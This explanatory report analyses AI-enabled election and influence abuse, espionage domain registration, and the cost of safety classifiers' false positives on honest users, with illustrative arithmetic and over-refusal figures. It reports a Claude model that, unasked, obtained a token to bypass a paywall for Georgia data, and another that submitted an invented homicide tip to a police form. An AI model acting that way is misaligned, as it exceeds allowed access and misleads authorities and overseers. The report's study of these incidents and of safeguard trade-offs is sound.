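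Two other OpenAI cases suggest that "Dark Clark" was not the only case of its kind. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that in August the company banned accounts in Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group that primarily targeted Americans and probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. One document that the group uploaded to ChatGPT was an internal paper, like the Russian memos. It set out the group's strategy, including how to set up social media accounts that would evade the platforms' detection systems.

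OpenAI concludes from its 30 cases that operations tend to reach further when they get material into real media outlets than when they rely on fake accounts. If so, limits on automated posting address the less effective method. The evidence is only moderately strong, because operations in real outlets may be easier to trace and measure.

DiResta accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but considers their effect on public opinion unresolved. Open Measures' *After the Vote*, based on monitoring social media around the 2026 midterms, found plenty of fraud rumors, many from accounts and communities that had spread similar claims about earlier elections. Some users seized on real power outages and machine errors at polling places. Such rumors can spread without a language model. The midterm rumors faded after President Trump said he was willing to accept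 the results, and they did not lead to disruption offline.

### A published case of domain registration

At least one case involves domain registration, though for espionage rather than election abuse. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian state-linked group that the company labels GTG-20006. The Pioneer's *Anthropic foils AI misuse for cyber, bio threats* (2026) reported that the group built "AI-driven workflows" that researched and registered domains, then set up the hosting for phishing emails. The group also had a phishing platform that imitated government organizations.

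Anthropic identified more than 20 organizations that the group had targeted in its planning, reconnaissance and live operations, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defense companies. These operations are far more serious than buying a misleading domain for a campaign site, but the registration step is much the same. The case confirms that the abuse Anthropic worried about in October 2024 can happen as part of a longer chain of automated work.

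The group may not have needed computer use for this, because many registrars let customers' software order domains without anyone clicking through a web page. A safeguard that checks the screen for a registrar's order form would miss such an order, but one that checks the model's commands might catch it.

The network of 70 fake outlets must also have needed web addresses. If its operators registered them by hand, Claude's records would not have shown the domains, and Anthropic would have had to infer from the articles that the network existed.

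### Government websites and uninstructed actions

There appears to be no published case of a customer using a model to flood a government website with bogus applications or fake public comments. The espionage group attacked government bodies, but breaking into a ministry is a different abuse from misusing a public form. The lack of published cases is weak evidence that this abuse is rare, because an agency that receives 20,000 fake comments may not realize that a model wrote them or know which company to tell.

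Two known incidents on government sites involved Anthropic's own use of Claude. In one, employees were using the model to pull public data for an internal statistics project. Without being asked, it requested a token, a code that lets software query a system, for a Georgia state dashboard. This let it bypass a paywall and obtain aggregate vote counts, according to *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026). *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms* (Compton, 2026) reports that Georgia officials said the model did not access voter files or the voter registration system.

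The direct harm seems small, since anyone could have bought the same data. But the incident exposes a gap in safeguards that look for a user's bad intentions, because the request was legitimate and the problem was how the model carried it out. Checking the model's actions would have been more likely to stop it than checking the request. Anthropic says it has since added measures to block such actions.

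The other incident happened during a test, when a Claude model submitted an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police web form. Anthropic disclosed the incident on October 9, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". The delay occurred even though Anthropic had full access to the test. Anthropic may monitor its tests differently from its customers' traffic, so the delay does not show how quickly it would notice a customer doing the same thing.

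## What blocking costs people with harmless requests

Because election abuse is rare, most of the people an election classifier blocks will have done nothing wrong. In Anthropic's October 2026 sample, about 0.002% of conversations, or 20 in a million, broke the company's election rules. A classifier that caught 95% of these and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations would flag 19 abusive conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones in every million. Both rates are illustrative, since developers don't appear to have published real ones for election classifiers.

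In a million conversations, this classifier flags 19 of the 20 violations and about 1,000 harmless conversations. The share of flags that are correct is

r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the base rate, r is the share of violations that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Here the result is about 1.9%. For even half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 53,000.

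The developer can move the threshold to block fewer harmless requests, but the classifier will then miss more misuse. This table shows three possible settings for the same million conversations, again with illustrative error rates.

| Threshold | Violations caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75% | 0.01% | 15 | 100 |
| Medium | 95% | 0.1% | 19 | 1,000 |
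| Low | 99% | 1% | about 20 | 10,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches four more violations and adds 900 false flags, or 225 for each additional violation. Lowering it from medium to low catches, on average, less than one more violation and adds 9,000 false flags. A developer might accept that many false flags to stop someone building a biological weapon, but probably not to stop a misleading leaflet.

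An average false positive rate also doesn't show who gets flagged. An election classifier is unlikely to flag a conversation about cooking, so its mistakes would fall mainly on the roughly 0.5% of conversations that concern elections. In the extreme case, all 1,000 false flags would fall on about 5,000 election conversations, and the classifier would interrupt one in five of them. The developer could accurately report a false positive rate of 0.1% even if the filter interrupted a civics teacher every day.

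### A second check and a milder response

Suppose a second-stage classifier confirms 95% of the correct flags and clears 95% of the false ones. That leaves 18 correct flags and 50 false ones, so about a quarter are correct. At five minutes each, a person could read the remaining 68 conversations in less than six hours, compared with about 85 hours for all 1,019 original flags. A reviewer who judges 95% of these conversations correctly would be left with 17 correct flags and two or three false ones.

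The real improvement would probably be smaller, because this calculation assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes. A fact-checker's article that quotes a fake notice about polling hours could mislead both classifiers, though a person would probably recognize it as a fact-check. Each check also wrongly clears a few violations. Human review is usually too slow to stop a purchase or a post, so it is more useful before a ban than before a block.

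The harm from a false flag depends on what the developer does with it. Suppose steering makes Claude ask whom the user represents, and an honest user needs ten seconds to answer. A thousand false flags would take up less than three hours of honest users' time in total. If each user instead lost twenty minutes' work to a block, the total would be more than 330 hours. If the developer banned people on the first flag, it could ban about a thousand innocent users to remove 19 offenders.

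Steering stops fewer determined abusers than blocking does, because they can lie in reply. But steering someone by mistake does little harm, so the developer can steer on weak evidence of misuse and block or ban only when the evidence is stronger.

### What weapons classifiers have cost

The best measurements come from weapons classifiers. When Sharma and colleagues tested the first Constitutional Classifiers on 5,000 conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real one. An increase of that size would add 3,800 refusals per million conversations.

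In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues had the successor score real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million. They compare this with the earlier 0.38%, which suggests that refusals fell by almost 90%. But the older figure is an increase measured in a small sample, and the newer one is a share of all queries. Their own figures for refusals on real traffic show a much smaller improvement:

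| Design | Queries refused |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 0.036% |
| Probe, followed by probe and classifier together | 0.050% |

The final design refused about a third fewer queries than the oldest design, but more than the two intermediate designs, which cost far more to run. All four refusal rates include correct refusals as well as false positives.

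Wrongful blocking also affects some users more than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. An earlier Anthropic classifier wrongly flagged 17.9% of a set of advanced biology questions. A chemistry student could therefore be blocked regularly by a filter even if it refuses only one query in 2,000 overall.

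### Claude Fable 5's false positives

Anthropic deliberately accepted many more false positives with Claude Fable 5. It released the model on June 9, 2026, with "almost all biology queries blocked". The next day, a writer for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?", and the system passed the question to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 was answering it normally. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reported that examples of the cybersecurity and biology filters were already spreading online and that the filters seemed "quite sensitive".

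Anthropic said that refining the filters first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It also argued that harmful and beneficial biology often look alike. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on LessWrong, pointed out that nobody had to use Fable 5 and that Opus 4.8 was still available on the same terms. This is a good defense of blocking in the chat app, where users got an answer from Opus when a filter flagged a request. It is weaker for API users. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the same flag there produced a refusal unless the customer had enabled a fallback.

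Users could also be charged for harmless requests that were blocked. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, the company charged for some requests it blocked before the model had written anything. These charges applied to the biology, distillation and language model development classifiers, which had the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Early blocks in other categories were free. Users who switched back to Fable 5 could set off the same classifier again, because the original request was still in the conversation.

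Since then, the filters have become stricter in some respects and looser in others. Fable 5 returned on July 1 after its suspension with a new classifier, which Montti (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* might cause more false positives. The biology update of August 2026 then cut handovers by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People can now ask Fable 5 about lab results and symptoms with much less risk of being switched to Opus 5, but it still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to that model.

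In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, partly because Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for a model better at hacking. Fable 5.2, released in November, keeps strong safeguards in both subjects.

None of these filters targets elections or fake accounts. Handing those requests to a weaker model would do little to prevent abuse, so someone wrongly flagged by an election classifier would more likely be asked a question or blocked.

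### Tests with political questions and agents

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests even without a classifier. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates among recent models, and that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics. Anthropic's summaries give no percentages, and "sensitive topics" covers much besides politics.

The most useful figure for political content comes from Anthropic's 600-prompt election test, in which Opus 4.7 handled all 300 legitimate requests appropriately. By the same arithmetic as for the harmful half, this result rules out a wrongful refusal rate above about 1% on similar prompts. The test does not measure how often the complete system, with classifiers and monitoring, interrupts an honest campaign.

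OpenAI and Anthropic also count refusals to discuss certain political topics against a model when they test it for political bias. Bernard questioned whether declining to discuss a topic is a sign of bias. His doubt seems right if the model declines equally for everyone. A classifier trained mostly on one party's false claims might flag that party's honest volunteers more often than other parties' volunteers, which would be more worrying. Developers would have to measure false positive rates separately for different political views to detect this, because an overall rate would not show the difference.

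There is less evidence about agents. When Tian and colleagues removed the malicious purpose from their 52 computer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused none of them. With so few tasks, the true refusal rate could be almost 6%, and the model is now old. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 kept helping with harmless and dual-use security tasks while refusing malicious ones about as often as other recent models. Both tests mainly concern computer security. There seems to be no public figure for how often an agent wrongly refuses to schedule a post, register a domain or fill in a government form.

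Agents also give a classifier more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, a harmless task of 50 steps has about a 4.9% chance of being interrupted by at least one false flag. The real figure could be lower, because false flags tend to cluster in the same tasks. Still, a threshold that works for a chatbot may be too low for an agent.

### Who bears the cost

Developers have not published counts of wrongful blocks in the four areas, but some of the likely victims are easy to identify.

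Blocking can hurt a school board candidate, who may have one subscription and two free evenings before the vote, more than a presidential campaign, which has writers and lawyers and can buy access from several AI companies. A classifier may also flag ordinary attacks on an opponent's record as misinformation, especially if it cannot check the record.

Civic groups that fight false claims have to handle them. A voter education group that wants to warn people about a fake notice will probably paste the notice into the conversation, which could trigger an election classifier. If the classifier also checked search results, as the classifiers on the Fable models do, it could react to a web page that the group had asked Claude to summarize.

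A misuse classifier might block a bakery on Chase Street from buying chasestreetbakery.com because the request looks like an attempt to imitate Chase, the bank. If the agent reports the problem, the owner can usually finish the order by hand in a few minutes. But if the owner left the agent to work alone overnight, someone else might buy the name first.

Some of the most harmful mistakes could affect people applying for public services. An applicant who uses an agent because of a disability, or because they read the form's language poorly, can't easily take over when the agent stops. A missed deadline might mean a month without food assistance. Account monitoring could also flag a caseworker who submits forty applications from one account in an afternoon as someone flooding the agency with fake ones.

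A ban can also affect people who never used the account. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on the developer site DEV, describes recent reports of whole companies losing access to Claude. If a charity that helps people with benefit forms lost access this way, its clients would lose the service too.

### Free expression and election integrity

People who oppose broad political limits argue that restrictions do the most harm when they apply to political speech. They don't think an AI company should decide which arguments it will help voters make. They also argue that a broad rule silences volunteers and small groups, while a wealthy campaign can pay people to write. In their view, opponents can rebut a false claim once it is made, but filtering an argument out prevents anyone from judging it.

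This debate has become partisan in the United States. Bernard reported that people on the right accuse companies' models of bias against conservative views, and that critics may regard a refusal as censorship. Anthropic has worked on a free expression project with three outside organizations, including The Future of Free Speech. Its users had also told it that its former ban on campaigning obstructed research and civic education.

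Supporters of broad limits point out that a person who stays home because of a false notice can't get that vote back, and that a correction may arrive after the polls have closed. They also argue that a thousand fake citizens drown out real ones and add nothing to the debate. In their view, a rule that covers only deception will miss much of it, because classifiers often can't distinguish honest posts from deceptive ones. They think a volunteer who has to write a leaflet without help loses very little compared with these harms. Anthropic's 2024 ban on campaigning reflected similar caution.

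People can worry about deceptive content without supporting a broad ban. In March 2026, Senator Mark Warner, Democrat of Virginia, wrote to technology companies recommending measures to prevent people from creating and spreading deceptive election content, and to make such content less credible. A supporter of free expression could accept many such measures. The two sides disagree mainly about how much honest speech to give up to stop more deception.

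Whether blocking is worth the burden on honest users depends partly on whether blocked abusers go elsewhere. The Brennan Center got at least some deceptive material from every image, video and audio tool it tried, so one company's strict rule may only send a determined abuser to a competitor. Honest users can switch too, but they are less likely to know which product will accept their request.

The low rate of misuse is also an argument against very broad limits. If about one election conversation in 250 breaks the rules, a system that refused the whole topic would turn away 249 harmless conversations for each prohibited one. A ban on campaign content alone would affect fewer people, but most of them would still be honest.

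Limits on answers about voting procedures are easier to defend because the facts are checkable, a mistake can make someone lose their vote, and the developer can send people to an official source. Google's ordinary search engine still had such a limit when Bernard tested it in June 2026. It left AI-generated answers out of its results for election queries, although Gemini and Google's AI Mode answered them. Searchers lost little because they still got the usual links.

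### Ways to reduce wrongful blocking

Developers can test harmful and harmless requests in matched pairs. One prompt might ask for a letter supporting a school tax, signed with the user's own name, and the other for the same letter signed by fifty invented neighbors. The system passes only if it helps with the first and declines the second. A classifier that flags everything about the school tax would get half of the prompts right but fail every pair, so scoring by pair shows when a classifier has learned only the topic. For its biology update, Anthropic similarly checked that the new classifier allowed more harmless requests and still generally reacted to harmful ones.

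Another option is to consider who is asking. Anthropic's usage policy names two programs, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program, through which eligible users can apply for adjusted safeguards. Accepted organizations can use Mythos, the same underlying model as Fable with fewer restrictions in their field, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The company recently expanded both programs.

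Neither program covers elections, domain registration or public services. Anthropic could probably verify an election office or a registered campaign easily, but a verified campaign could still run fake accounts. Verification would also favor established organizations. A group of neighbors opposing a new road may have no registration papers, and some people would rather not identify themselves to an AI company to write about politics.

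Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a less formal approach, in which the company considers "account trust signals" to reduce false positives, but it does not specify the signals. A long record of harmless use would be a sensible one, because misuse is less likely from such an account and a single high score is therefore weaker evidence of it. But someone who opens an account to apply for food assistance has no record, and someone planning abuse can build one by using an account harmlessly for long enough.

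Appeals correct some mistakes afterwards. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* gives an appeal form for banned users and an email address for people who think they were warned by mistake. Someone who has a single request blocked can usually edit the message, try another model or send feedback. Anthropic uses reports of wrongly blocked requests to narrow its Fable safeguards, which may help later users but doesn't complete the interrupted task.

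The success rate of appeals has risen. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that users filed 36,000 appeals in the second half of 2024 and the company overturned 1,500 bans, or about 4.2% of the appeals. In the first half of 2026, the share was 10.6%.

Since November 12, 2026, Anthropic's policy has also stated that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Rijo noted that the previous version said Anthropic might block outputs "when inputs violate" the policy, which implied that a blocked user had broken the rules. The new wording fits the example much better, since nearly all the flags there were false.

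The protection is limited because the same policy lets Anthropic act on a suspicion and doesn't specify how many blocks justify one. Repeated flags are usually stronger evidence than one flag, but only if the classifier's mistakes are unrelated. A group that checks false claims about voting could trigger the same mistake every day and get dozens of flags in a week, while an influence operation that words its requests carefully gets one. If Anthropic ranked accounts by number of flags, it would investigate the fact-checkers first, and they would depend on a reviewer reading their conversations to clear them.
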